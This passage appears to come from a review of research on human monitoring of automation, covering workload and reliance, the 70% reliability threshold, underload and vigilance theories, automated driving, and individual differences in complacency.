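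Parasuraman and Riley reviewed this evidence in 1997 and concluded that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that its use is hard to predict because these factors interact and people differ greatly.

### The price of an operator's time

A comparison of expected losses can describe both decisions. The illustration below does not come from any of the studies. Let *w* be the loss on other tasks when the operator spends one second on this one. This loss is close to zero when the operator has nothing else to do, and it rises with load.

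Let *L* be the loss from an error that nobody corrects. An operator doing the task by hand takes *m* seconds and makes an error with probability *h*. The automation has reliability *r*. Checking it takes *c* seconds, including any correction, and catches a fraction *d* of its errors. The expected costs are:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do the task by hand | *wm* + *hL* |
| Use the automation without checking | (1 − *r*)*L* |
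| Use the automation and check it | *wc* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)*L* |

Checking is worthwhile if the time it takes costs less than the errors it prevents:

*wc* < (1 − *r*)*dL*.

Suppose an uncorrected error loses the operator 100 points. Doing the task by hand takes 20 seconds and leads to an error 5% of the time. Checking the automation's output takes 5 seconds and catches 90% of its errors. A second of the operator's time is worth 0.5 points at low load and 3 points at high load.

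| Choice | Cost at low load | Cost at high load |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 15 | 65 |
| 90% reliable aid, unchecked | 10 | 10 |
| 90% reliable aid, checked | 3.5 | 16 |
| 60% reliable aid, unchecked | 40 | 40 |
| 60% reliable aid, checked | 6.5 | 19 |

At low load, the operator should use the 90% reliable aid and check it. At high load, the operator should use the same aid without checking it, because a check takes time worth 15 points and prevents an expected loss of only 9. Checking this aid stops being worthwhile when time is worth more than 1.8 points per second. The 60% reliable aid is worth checking at both loads. However, a busy operator who believes there is no time to check, and so chooses only between trusting this aid and working by hand, would still do better to trust it.

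By this standard, an operator who never checks the better aid at high load is not complacent, despite missing all of its errors. The same reasoning applies to how often an operator should sample a display. In the earlier calculation for the gauges, with two failures per block and a miss weighted the same as 100 glances, the best detection rate was 70%. If a heavier load doubles the weight of each glance, the best rate falls to 40%.

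However, mistakes often have worse consequences when load is high, as when a crew is busy with an engine fire. With the points deducted for checking under high load in the example, checking the 90% reliable aid becomes worthwhile again once an error loses the operator more than about 167 points. Hurrying makes checking less worthwhile because hurried checks catch fewer errors. Like the glance calculation, this one assumes that operators know how reliable the aid is.

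### The 70% threshold

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to establish how reliable an aid must be to help at all. In 2007 they combined the results of 22 studies of automation that detects or diagnoses problems, comparing people with and without an aid. The joint performance of person and aid rose linearly with the aid's reliability. It matched unaided performance at about 70% reliability, so an aid below that level was on average worse than none.

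A single figure overstates the precision of the estimate. Wickens and Dixon gave it a standard error of 14 points, or a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 97%. Onnasch and colleagues cite an interval of 65% to 75%, which would require a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the larger error is right, we cannot tell from the studies whether a typical aid with 60% or 80% reliability helps or harms.

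An aid's reliability affected performance more when people had a heavy workload. Wickens and Dixon inferred that busy people depend on an aid to save effort for their other tasks, and keep depending on it even when it is poor. This fits the calculation above, in which high load makes even a 60% reliable aid preferable to working by hand. Another possible explanation is that busy people want to correct a poor aid's mistakes but can't do it well. Telling the two explanations apart would require recording what people checked as well as how they performed.

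Some people instead compensate too much for an unreliable aid. In several experiments by Dixon's group, an alarm that was less than 70% reliable missed many events, and operators gave the alarmed task so much attention that they maintained their performance on it. According to Onnasch and colleagues, these operators did worse on their other tasks than people with no alarm. An aid can therefore leave a person worse off even when it doesn't cause them to miss more failures.

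The Berlin alarm experiment tested the threshold because its least reliable alarm, at 68.75%, fell just below it. Onnasch and colleagues found that people with this alarm looked at the gauges for as long as people with no alarm, so it saved them no attention. Their average tracking error rose from 118 to 127 pixels over the three blocks, while every other group's fell. But they had started with the lowest error of any group, and by the last block all five groups were between 125 and 130 pixels, so they did not end up clearly worse than the people without an alarm.

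Participants in the same experiment judged the less reliable alarms fairly accurately but underestimated the better ones. They rated the 87.5% reliable alarm at 80% and the 93.75% reliable one at 87%. They still looked at the gauges less with these alarms than people did with the least reliable one. Overestimating a good alarm's reliability therefore does not explain why these operators relied on it, at least over half an hour.

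### Reliance and compliance

A single reliability figure does not distinguish an alarm's misses from its false alarms. In Meyer's scheme, misses should reduce reliance (staying idle when no alarm sounds), while false alarms should reduce compliance (acting when one sounds).

The two kinds of error should therefore harm concurrent tasks in different ways. An operator who knows that an alarm misses failures has to keep checking the raw data even while the alarm is silent. For example, a 2-second look every 10 seconds takes up a fifth of the operator's time. False alarms interrupt the operator only when they sound. Three of them in ten minutes, at 10 seconds each, take up a twentieth of the operator's time. In this example, misses take four times as much time from other tasks as false alarms do.

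But in a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, false alarms did more harm overall than misses. Thirty-two students did a tracking task and monitored a system with an automated aid. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. This may be because a false alarm is obvious to an operator who checks it, whereas many misses go unnoticed. Someone who keeps finding false alarms may start to doubt the whole system and look at the raw data even when the alarm is silent. In extreme cases, people stop responding to the alarm.

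### Experiments that change the load

Sara McBride, Wendy Rogers and Arthur Fisk varied workload in two experiments published in 2011. Participants used an aid that was 70% reliable while doing a second task at low, moderate or high load. Younger adults performed worse at high load and complied with the aid more, even when it was wrong, so they were less likely to detect its false alarms. Older adults also performed worse, but their use of the aid did not change with load.

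In a 2004 study of how people detect deception in information systems, David Biros and colleagues found that people with a high task load used the automation more, to keep up with their work, whether or not they trusted it. This is evidence for Riley's view that workload can affect reliance separately from trust.

The type of concurrent task may matter as well as its difficulty. In *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, Phillips and Madhavan asked 81 students to look for knives in X-ray images of luggage. Each image appeared for three seconds, followed by a text message with advice from a 70% reliable aid. During one of two blocks of 200 bags, each student also counted either a word or a symbol in text beside the image, or a word or a sound in a song. Under multiple resource theory, counting words should interfere most with reading the aid's messages,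 while counting symbols or sounds should interfere with searching the image.

The table shows how often students agreed with the aid, without and then with the counting task.

| Counting task | Agreed when the aid reported a knife | Agreed when the aid reported no knife |
|---|---|---|
| Word in text | 58% → 65% | 66% → 68% |
| Symbol in text | 66% → 68% | 69% → 69% |
| Word in song | 74% → 70% | 70% → 67% |
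| Sound in song | 65% → 72% | 70% → 70% |

Compliance rose in three groups and fell in the fourth, while reliance barely changed. The differences between the groups' responses fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054 for compliance and p = 0.062 for reliance). The groups also differed by up to 16 points before a counting task was added. The group that listened for a word started highest, so its decline could partly be a return towards the average.

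Higher compliance was of doubtful benefit in this task, because only one bag in five contained a knife. If the aid was equally accurate for bags with and without a knife, it correctly flagged 28 of the 40 knives in a block but also flagged 48 harmless bags. Only 37% of its knife reports were then correct, compared with 90% of its reports that a bag was clear. Most of the extra bags that students stopped by agreeing with more knife reports would have been harmless, unless they chose well which reports to accept.

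In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 US Army aviators completed four five-minute trials on the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They could choose to automate any of its four tasks, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, but the aviators used it about equally at both levels. Neither their general trust in automation nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it.

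Aviators were more likely to accept a prompt when they felt busy. The average workload rating was 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. This is only a correlation, and since prompts appeared when performance was poor, a struggling aviator might have had several reasons to accept. The researchers also found no difference in automation use between two sequences of task periods. But both sequences mixed easy and hard periods, with average difficulty ratings of 6.0 and 7.2 if the periods were equally long, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when load goes from low to high.

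The aviators' own choices fit the calculation based on the value of time better. They switched on the automation for fuel management in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for the radio in only 25 and the gauges in 24. Fuel and tracking need frequent adjustment, so automating them saves the most time. The aviators performed better with more automation but did not report a lower workload. Ranes and colleagues suggested that the aviators kept monitoring the automated tasks, which would have left them with part of the work.

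### Why load does not always increase reliance

Switching automation on also takes time and thought. Alex Kirlik argued in 1993 that an operator may do best to leave an aid unused if setting it up and supervising it takes more effort than it saves. In the price-of-time example, that would mean adding a penalty to each automated choice, and the penalty would grow with load because *w* does. In a crisis, an aid that takes 20 seconds to set up is no help with a 20-second task. This may be why load has a clearer effect when people only have to accept a message or prompt.

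A difficult situation can also raise workload and lower trust at the same time. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, modelled this with 16 people in a driving simulator. The participants could switch the automation on and off as they drove through a city with construction zones. They periodically rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. In the model, each of these states changes from one second to the next according to

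*x*(*t* + 1) = *ax*(*t*) + *bz*(*t*) + *c*,

where *x* is the state and *z* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The value of *a* sets how much of the previous state persists, *b* is the effect of the zone, and *c* allows for a steady drift. The driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, or perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one.

For the drivers whose ratings the model fitted well, construction zones on average raised workload and perceived risk and lowered trust. Higher workload favours relying on the automation, while higher perceived risk and lower trust count against it, so an experiment that varied only road difficulty could find that reliance rose, fell or stayed the same. The two gaze studies with tracking and gauge tasks also found opposite effects of load on trust.

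For 13 of the 16 drivers in Jeevanandam and Jain's study, the model was correct more than 80% of the time about when they used the automation. Workload crossed its threshold and affected reliance for only one of them. Jeevanandam and Jain thought this was because the drivers had no second task, and watching the automation alone did not create enough load. Workload may therefore still affect reliance when a driver has a second task.

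The one driver who responded to workload also shows how hard such behaviour is to predict. The model was 91% accurate when the researchers fitted it to this person's whole drive, but only 41% accurate when they fitted it to the first half and tested it on the second. The driver's workload ratings had not changed in the first half, so the model could not learn from them. All seven earlier computer models of reliance that Jeevanandam and Jain list include trust, but only one includes workload.

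The experiments conflict partly because they use one word for different behaviours. Riley measured whether people handed a task over, McBride whether they believed an aid, and the Berlin group how much they looked at what the automation was handling. An operator can do more of one and less of another. For example, someone under pressure might refuse to switch on an unfamiliar autopilot but obey every alarm without checking it.

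### Advice from AI systems

In a 2023 paper on AI advice, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In five studies with 731 people, participants looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They were less likely to accept its wrong answers when its explanations were easier to check or when a correct answer earned more money. The difficulty of the task also affected how often they accepted wrong answers. The experiments varied the effort and reward of checking within one task, not the demands of a concurrent one, so they support the idea that people weigh effort against benefit more than they show an effect of multitasking.

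Security analysts face the same choice with automated alerts. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. At one minute each, reading all 4,484 would take about 75 hours.

One proposed system for submarine crews would allocate the operator's limited capacity to review AI output. It would estimate the crew's load from information the vessel already records, such as its depth, manoeuvres and the number of nearby contacts. When the load was high, the AI would handle more of the low-value alerts itself and show the operator only the riskiest steps in its reasoning. When the load was low, the operator would review more cases in full.

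The design allows for the possibility that load and danger rise together by estimating the submarine's exposure to attack separately from the crew's load. High exposure makes it more likely to pass an alert to a person. Conklin and colleagues also recognise that letting the AI handle more cases could teach operators to approve its work without thinking, so they would record every hidden alert and regularly require people to review a sample. They have not yet tested whether the vessel's data can predict when people will review alerts badly. If the data adds nothing to the AI's own estimate of its confidence, there is no reason to base the workload on it.

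## Too little workload

Busy operators may check automation less, but operators with nothing else to do can also monitor it poorly. Some monitor it very well, but in the 1996 experiment, people with only one very simple display to watch missed more than half of its failures. Researchers often blame underload, but they disagree about how it works and even about whether watching automation is light work.

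### From electric shocks to workload

Textbooks often illustrate underload with an upside-down U curve. Performance is poor when demand is very low, best in the middle, and poor again when demand is very high. They usually credit the curve to the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, whose 1908 experiment measured how fast mice learned.

Yerkes and Dodson trained mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where they received an electric shock. They varied the strength of the shock, and changed the lighting to make the boxes easier or harder to tell apart. They counted how many trials each mouse needed before it stopped making mistakes. When the choice was moderately difficult, mice learned fastest with a medium shock. When it was hard, a fairly weak shock worked best. When it was easy, stronger shocks led to faster learning, so the results didn't form an upside-down U over the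 range they tried. They had only two to four mice for each combination of shock and lighting.

The result gradually became a claim about workload. In 1955 the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that people perform best at a medium level of arousal, and drew a similar curve. Two years later Peter Broadhurst held rats under water for up to eight seconds before they swam through a maze, and presented the results as support for a "Yerkes-Dodson law" about motivation. Other writers put anxiety or stress on the horizontal axis, and human factors researchers put workload there.

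Each of these substitutions is an assumption that needs its own evidence. For example, arousal and workload can move in opposite directions. Someone watching a quiet display may be drowsy yet find the work exhausting, and it is unclear where on the curve that person belongs.

### Shrinking capacity

Young and Stanton proposed a possible explanation for the curve in *Attention and automation*. Their malleable attentional resources theory holds that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when demand falls. They argued that automation can do harm by reducing a workload that was already manageable.

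Suppose an operator has a capacity of 10 units, watching the automation takes 2, and dealing with a failure takes 7. The operator can cope with the failure if capacity is fixed, but not if it has shrunk to 5 during a long quiet period. The theory therefore predicts that people will do worst when demand suddenly rises after a period of low demand.

In the two researchers' main experiment, published in 2002, people drove a simulator by hand, with automated speed control, with automated steering, or with both. When they had time to spare, they judged whether pairs of rotated shapes in a corner of the screen matched. The researchers divided the number of correct answers by the time drivers spent looking at the shapes and used the result as a measure of capacity. With more automation, drivers got fewer answers right per second of looking.

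A driver with plenty of time has no reason to hurry. For example, a driver might give 20 correct answers in 40 seconds of looking during manual driving, and 40 in 100 seconds with automation. The driver has then slowed from one answer every 2 seconds to one every 2.5. This could be because the driver's capacity shrank or because the driver worked at a more relaxed pace, and it is hard to tell which from the experiment.

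Recordings of brain activity avoid this problem, because people do not choose how strongly their brains respond to a sound. In a 2017 simulator study by Ignacio Solís-Marcos and colleagues, 20 drivers rated manual driving as more mentally demanding than partially automated driving, but their brains responded more strongly to occasional odd sounds during manual driving. If capacity were fixed, the easier task should have left more of it for the sounds. The result fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that the drivers' minds wandered during automated driving.

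### Wandering minds

Mind wandering is thinking about something unrelated to the task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviewed studies in which mind wandering took up 24% to 60% of people's time. It is more common when a task is easy, familiar, monotonous or long, and watching reliable automation is often all four. On this account, the operator has the same capacity but uses some of it for other thoughts.

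The main evidence from aviation is an experiment by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler. Pilots flew approaches in a simulator with different amounts of automation, and the researchers interrupted them at set times to ask what they were thinking about. Pilots with more automation were more likely to report unrelated thoughts when they did not need to interact with it. Designers of cockpit automation had hoped pilots would use the free time to plan ahead. Gouraud and colleagues also report that pilots whose minds had wandered sometimes forgot a position report they had been told to make.

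It is harder to show that mind wandering causes missed automation failures. Pilots may let their minds wander when they judge, correctly, that nothing needs their attention. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency frees capacity for unrelated thoughts, but they acknowledge that a stray thought might instead come first and lead the operator to check less.

### Watching as hard work

In their 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews rejected the view that watching is undemanding. They argued that an observer who must keep deciding whether a signal is present gets no chance to rest and gradually uses up the capacity needed to decide. People who have just finished a long watch often rate its workload as high on the NASA-TLX.

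Their physical evidence came from ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain. In a 2003 study by Edward Hitchcock and colleagues, observers did a simulated air traffic control task for 40 minutes, and some received cues that a signal might be about to appear. Detection and blood flow both declined least when the cues were always right, presumably because those observers did not have to watch closely the whole time. In related experiments, blood flow did not decline in people who looked at the same kind of display with nothing to detect, so sitting still in front of a screen was not enough to cause the decline.

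Eric Greenlee and colleagues applied this account to cars. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people spent 40 minutes in a simulated automated car, watching for hazards that the automation might not handle. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful.

Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers. They had to spot vehicles that had stopped dangerously at intersections and distinguish them from vehicles that had stopped safely, but did not have to steer, brake or accelerate. At best they got close to 88% right in the first ten minutes, and accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over the 40-minute drive. The researchers varied how demanding the monitoring was, which may explain the wide range.

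These drivers had no concurrent task, so competition from other work cannot explain the decline. Patricia DeLucia, one of the researchers, suggested that people may get used to the car driving and become complacent. But the drivers already knew that the automation could not detect these hazards, so growing trust is a less likely explanation than it would be if the failures had been unexpected. High workload ratings do not identify the cause either, because staying alert while bored may itself take effort.

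Some older evidence also counts against a simple version of depletion. In one of Mackworth's clock experiments, observers got a telephone message partway through the watch urging them to do better, and their detection recovered for a while. If they had run out of capacity, encouragement should not have helped much. Defenders of depletion can reply that the benefit soon wore off.

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that motivation helps only modestly because biology may limit how long people can watch well. They cite a review of military, medical, nuclear and other work in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. They acknowledge that caffeine and the stimulant modafinil can greatly reduce the decline, and that the evidence does not prove a fixed limit. They probably overinterpret the review's large effect sizes, which they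 take to mean that time on watch alone explains most of the variation in performance. The review measures effect size with partial eta squared, which leaves out variation due to other factors, in many designs including stable differences between people, so it can be large even when time explains a small part of the total variation.

The three accounts agree that people who only watch will miss things, but they differ on other points.

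| Account | What goes wrong | How demanding watching should feel | Effect of a small extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malleable resources | Capacity shrinks to match low demand | Undemanding | Helps, by keeping capacity up |
| Mind wandering | Capacity goes to unrelated thoughts | Boring, with little demand | Helps, if it displaces those thoughts |
| Resource depletion | Watching uses up capacity | Demanding | Usually harms, by adding demand |

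### How much work automation removes

All three accounts depend on how demanding it is to supervise automation, and driving provides the most measurements. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) averaged drivers' own workload ratings across 32 studies and used 12 studies to compare how many tasks drivers completed on an in-car display. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. In highly automated driving, as they defined it, the car controls both speed and steering.

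| | Manual driving | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Display tasks completed, relative to manual driving | 100% | 112% | 261% |

Cruise control lowered the ratings by only 5 points, while automating steering as well lowered them by 21, or almost half. A likely reason is that a driver who steers has to look at the road and correct the car's course at least every 3 seconds, which leaves little time for a display. When the car steers itself, the driver can look away for much longer.

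But a newer review, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), found no significant difference in workload between manual driving and partial automation, in which the car controls speed and steering but the driver must keep watching the road. The review analysed 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Drivers were still more likely to look away from the road and take up other activities when the automation was on.

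The two reviews may disagree because they cover different driver tasks. The 2014 category included systems that let drivers stop watching for long periods, whereas Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that involved only such systems. Automated steering may save drivers little effort if they have to supervise it. The reviews also used different measures. The older average came from questionnaires alone, while the newer one combined questionnaires with heart rate, brain activity and reaction times, and these measures often give conflicting results.

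Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee (2019) found that drivers' workload ratings disagreed with their response times in a study of 16 drivers on real roads. According to Vasta and Biondi's summary, drivers experienced with automation rated their workload lower when the automation was on, and inexperienced drivers reported no difference. But their responses to a separate signal were slower with automation, which researchers usually take as a sign of higher workload.

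The difference in workload between automated and manual driving also depends on how long people drive. In a 2013 simulator study by Dyani Saxby and colleagues, the two groups gave similar workload ratings after 10 and 30 minutes, but after 50 minutes the manual drivers rated their workload higher. In 2022, Greenlee's group compared the two kinds of driving in 26 young adults who drove for 40 minutes. Detection fell more steeply with automation, but the two groups' overall workload ratings did not differ, so rated workload cannot explain the steeper decline.

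Automation can also make people sleepy. Association for Psychological Science's *How Monotony Promotes Sleepiness in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a simulator study in which well-rested people became noticeably tired within 35 minutes of automated driving, while well-rested manual drivers showed almost no fatigue in an hour. Among sleep-deprived people, half of those using automation were moderately tired after 20 minutes, but manual drivers reached that level only after 45 to 50 minutes. Researchers call tiredness from monotony "passive fatigue", and *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* treats it as a possible cause of the vigilance decrement, alongside resource depletion.

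### Can an extra task help a bored monitor?

Some experiments on manual driving suggest that a second task can help when the workload is too low. In 2011 Paul Atchley and Mark Chan had 45 people drive a long, monotonous simulated road with no other task, with a word task throughout, or with a word task only near the end. The late word task improved steering and lane keeping when drivers' attention was at its lowest. In 2009 Pnina Gershon and colleagues found that a trivia quiz reduced signs of fatigue in monotonous driving, but only while the quiz lasted.

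These drivers were steering, so they had to keep paying attention to the road. Someone watching automation can neglect it for minutes without consequence, which makes an interesting extra task riskier. In a simulator experiment by de Winter and Stanton, automation generally improved participants' scores on a secondary task and reduced the effort they reported. They reacted quickly to obvious events, such as a pedestrian crossing or the car ahead braking. But they often failed to react when the automation failed while their own car was moving slowly, so having a second task did not protect them from a failure that was hard to notice.

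Other studies concern cars that warn the driver before handing back control. In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues examined how unrelated tasks affect driver fatigue in such cars. The driver can stop watching the road until the warning comes, so a game that keeps the driver awake could be useful. It could be dangerous, however, in a car that fails without warning.

How people use their spare capacity matters a great deal. de Winter and colleagues found that automation can make drivers more aware of their surroundings than manual driving does if they are told, or have a reason, to look for objects around them. Drivers who take up unrelated tasks become less aware than manual drivers. Asking a monitor to report what the display shows might therefore work better than a quiz, because it keeps their eyes on the display. Temporary manual control has the same advantage.

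This helps explain how both underload and concurrent tasks can harm monitoring. Extra work may make operators more alert, and so more likely to recognise a silent failure when they look at it, but it leaves them less time to look. The table uses invented figures.

| Extra work | Looks in time | Recognises the failure | Detects the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| A little, by voice | 90% | 75% | 68% |
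| Two manual tasks on other parts of the screen | 40% | 80% | 32% |

An extra task helps only if it improves recognition by a larger proportion than it reduces looking. Here the spoken task raises recognition by a quarter and reduces looking by about a twentieth. In 1993, people who watched only the gauges already caught nearly every failure, so adding the tracking and fuel tasks could barely improve their alertness but could greatly disrupt their sampling of the gauges. A spoken task during a long, dull watch is more promising, but if the depletion account is right, its benefit should also fade as the extra demand accumulates.

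### Does the curve predict anything?

The invented figures produce an upside-down U even though nobody's capacity shrinks. Many mechanisms could produce the same shape, so finding it would not show which account is correct. The curve is also hard to refute if researchers do not say beforehand where its peak lies. They can say people were underloaded if added work improves monitoring, and overloaded if it makes monitoring worse. If nothing changes, the two conditions may have fallen on either side of the peak.

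Researchers often measure drivers' workload by how fast they respond to a small signal every few seconds, with slow responses indicating a high load. Yet when Francesco Biondi and colleagues found in 2018 that drivers responded worse with partial automation, they interpreted this as a sign of lower workload. If performance suffers when workload is either too low or too high, the responses alone cannot show which is the case.

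Physiological measures can provide a separate check but have not yet resolved the question. In *Physiological Markers of Vigilance Variation in a Supervisory Task*, Maille, Salomone and colleagues (2022) had nine people supervise a simulated autopilot for 48 minutes while watching for 16 alarms. Heart-rate variation and time spent with eyes closed both increased, which suggests falling vigilance, and average fatigue ratings rose from 4 to 4.8. The researchers could not readily link these changes to performance. Heart-rate variation was also greater when alarms were more frequent, whereas if underload were the cause, vigilance should have been worst when they were rare.

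A fair test would need at least three levels of demand, because two points cannot show a peak. Researchers would have to measure demand separately from performance, keep the time on watch equal, and state in advance which level should be best. They could also test a neglected prediction based on the mouse experiments, where the most effective shock was weaker when the choice was harder. The equivalent for workload is that operators with a hard-to-read display would do best with less extra work than operators with an easy-to-read one.

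Malleable resources theory predicts that, after equal time on task, people respond worse to a sudden emergency if their preceding work was light, whereas the depletion account predicts a worse response if it was heavy. Saxby and colleagues compared drivers in an automated car with drivers who had to steer through constant gusts of wind, and those in the automated car responded more slowly when a van pulled out in front of them. This favours an underload explanation for sudden events, but it does not necessarily mean that capacity had shrunk, since the drivers in the automated car had also become less engaged and had to take back control.

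Even a peak found in the laboratory might not apply on the road. Cabrall (2016) found little overlap between the tasks that showed the classic vigilance decrement and those used to study vigilance in driving. A person watching a clock hand has one signal to detect, while a driver can look at traffic, signs and mirrors. The same automation may therefore leave one driver underloaded on an empty motorway and another fully occupied in a city.

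## Differences between people, and training

Average detection rates don't show the large differences between people. In the 1993 multi-task experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, as many as half of the people with constant-reliability automation caught no failures in one ten-minute block. If some people are much more prone to complacency than others, an employer could try to select people who monitor well or train those who monitor poorly.

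Part of this spread was due to chance. The group probably had 12 people, half of whom faced two failures per block and half seven. Someone who detects 33% of failures on average would miss both failures in a two-failure block 45% of the time, and all seven in a seven-failure block 6% of the time. Even if everyone had been equally good at detecting failures, about three of the 12 would have caught none in a typical block, and more in the worst block.

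Luck cannot explain all the variation in how many failures people catch. Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, gave 120 non-pilots the same three tasks, with automation that stayed at 25%, 50% or 87.5% reliability. Participants detected an average of 59%, 46% and 42% of failures, respectively. At every level of reliability, some participants caught no failures in at least one block. If blocks had the usual 16 faults, people with the least reliable automation had 12 failures to catch in each. Someone who detects 59% of failures would miss all 12 about once in 45,000 blocks, and that group completed only 240. Some of its members must have been far worse monitors than others, or have stopped monitoring for a while.

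### Complacency potential

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, distinguished complacent behaviour from a person's potential for it, which consists of attitudes such as overconfidence in automation. They suggested that these attitudes might lead to complacent behaviour only in certain situations, such as when the operator is tired, busy or new to the equipment. A pilot might skip a checklist item for years without harm, until that item fails when the crew is overloaded.

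They wrote the Complacency Potential Rating Scale to measure these attitudes. It has 20 statements, four of which are unscored fillers. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5, so scores can range from 16 to 80. The statements are about everyday devices of the time. For example, one is about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller, and another is about programming a video recorder to tape a television programme. The 139 students who first completed the scale scored 58 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.

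The researchers reported an alpha of 0.90 for the scale. Alpha is a measure of how consistently people answer the different items, and values near 1 indicate high consistency. But this figure is hard to reconcile with their factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of items that people answer alike. The strongest factor had an eigenvalue of 3.05, which means that it accounted for 19% of the variation in the 16 scored items. If the items vary about equally, alpha can then be at most

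(16/15) × (1 − 1/3.05) = 0.72.

A later study measured 0.74 with 12 of the items, close to this limit. The scale is probably less consistent than its developers believed.

Singh and colleagues (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, tested whether complacency potential predicted missed failures. Their 24 participants, who were not pilots, monitored automated gauges while tracking and managing fuel. The researchers split the participants at the median complacency-potential score. Among the high scorers, complacency potential correlated at −0.42 with the detection rate, so people with higher scores in this group tended to catch fewer failures.

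This is weak evidence. The correlation of −0.42 comes from only 12 people, half of the 24 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.80 to +0.20, so there may be no relation at all. The correlation also appeared only after the split, although the idea of complacency potential doesn't imply that it should matter only in people who have a lot of it. Half of the participants had automation with constant reliability, which lowers detection sharply. If several of the highest scorers were in that condition, and the researchers did not correct for it, the type of automation could have produced the correlation.

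### The revised scale

In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) introduced a new scale because the old one mostly measured trust in particular devices, some of them obsolete. The ten new items cover using and monitoring automation in general, and many mention being busy. The researchers tested the items online on 500 paid workers and kept the answers of 475.

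The items formed two separate scales. Five are about using automation to reduce workload, such as "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." The other five are about monitoring, such as "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." Scores on the two scales correlated at only 0.14, so people who like to hand work to automation do not necessarily think it needs little monitoring. This fits the evidence that workload affects whether people switch automation on and how they check it in different ways.

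The researchers then asked participants to imagine being very busy and say how often they would monitor automation in five situations, including riding in a self-driving car and flying a full passenger jet on autopilot. The table shows how each questionnaire correlated with their answers.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with intended monitoring |
|---|---|
| Original complacency scale | −0.08 |
| New scale, easing workload | −0.07 |
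| General tendency to trust machines | −0.15 |
| High expectations of automation | −0.25 |
| New scale, monitoring | −0.38 |

People who saw less point in monitoring said they would do less of it. (The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this relationship, but this reading fits how the researchers scored the items.) The monitoring items improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the other questionnaires, while the original scale predicted almost nothing.

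However, asking people whether monitoring is a waste of time and then how often they would monitor is close to asking the same question twice. Even so, the correlation of −0.38 between the two accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the answers. Merritt and colleagues acknowledged that people may behave differently when the stakes are real, and recommended testing the scale against eye movements or missed failures. They also found that responses to the original scale fit neither the four groups of complacency attitudes reported in 1993 nor a single overall score.

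### Ability, personality and confidence

Ability to pay attention seems a more promising predictor than attitude. The three studies in *Cognitive Predictors of Vigilance* (1993) found that people who were quick and accurate at demanding visual searches were also better at telling signals from non-signals in vigilance tasks. But those tasks involved no automation. Prediction is also harder because vigilance depends partly on the task. In the 1960s, Donald Buckner and colleagues found that people performed consistently from one session to the next, but those who did well on one kind of vigilance task did not necessarily do well on another.

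The role of working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, is less certain. In an experiment with a targeting task and an automated aid, people's working memory capacity did not predict how complacent they were, but they were more complacent when the automation demanded less of their working memory. Capacity may matter more after the automation has failed. People often respond late to the second of two consecutive automation failures, a delay known as cognitive lock-up. Its length varies considerably between people, and *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures* examined working memory and sustained attention as possible reasons.

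Extraversion had no relation to monitoring in the 24-person validation study. Participants who initially felt more energetic detected more failures of constant-reliability automation. However, energy is a temporary state, so an employer cannot select people for it. Wohleber and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied both lasting traits and temporary states in people operating several simulated drones.

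In *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, DeVries (2001) studied complacency potential, proneness to boredom and everyday lapses of attention, and concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent. In a related experiment, complacency potential correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and 0.71 with everyday lapses. If these figures are typical, the original complacency potential scale may partly measure absent-mindedness rather than attitudes to automation.

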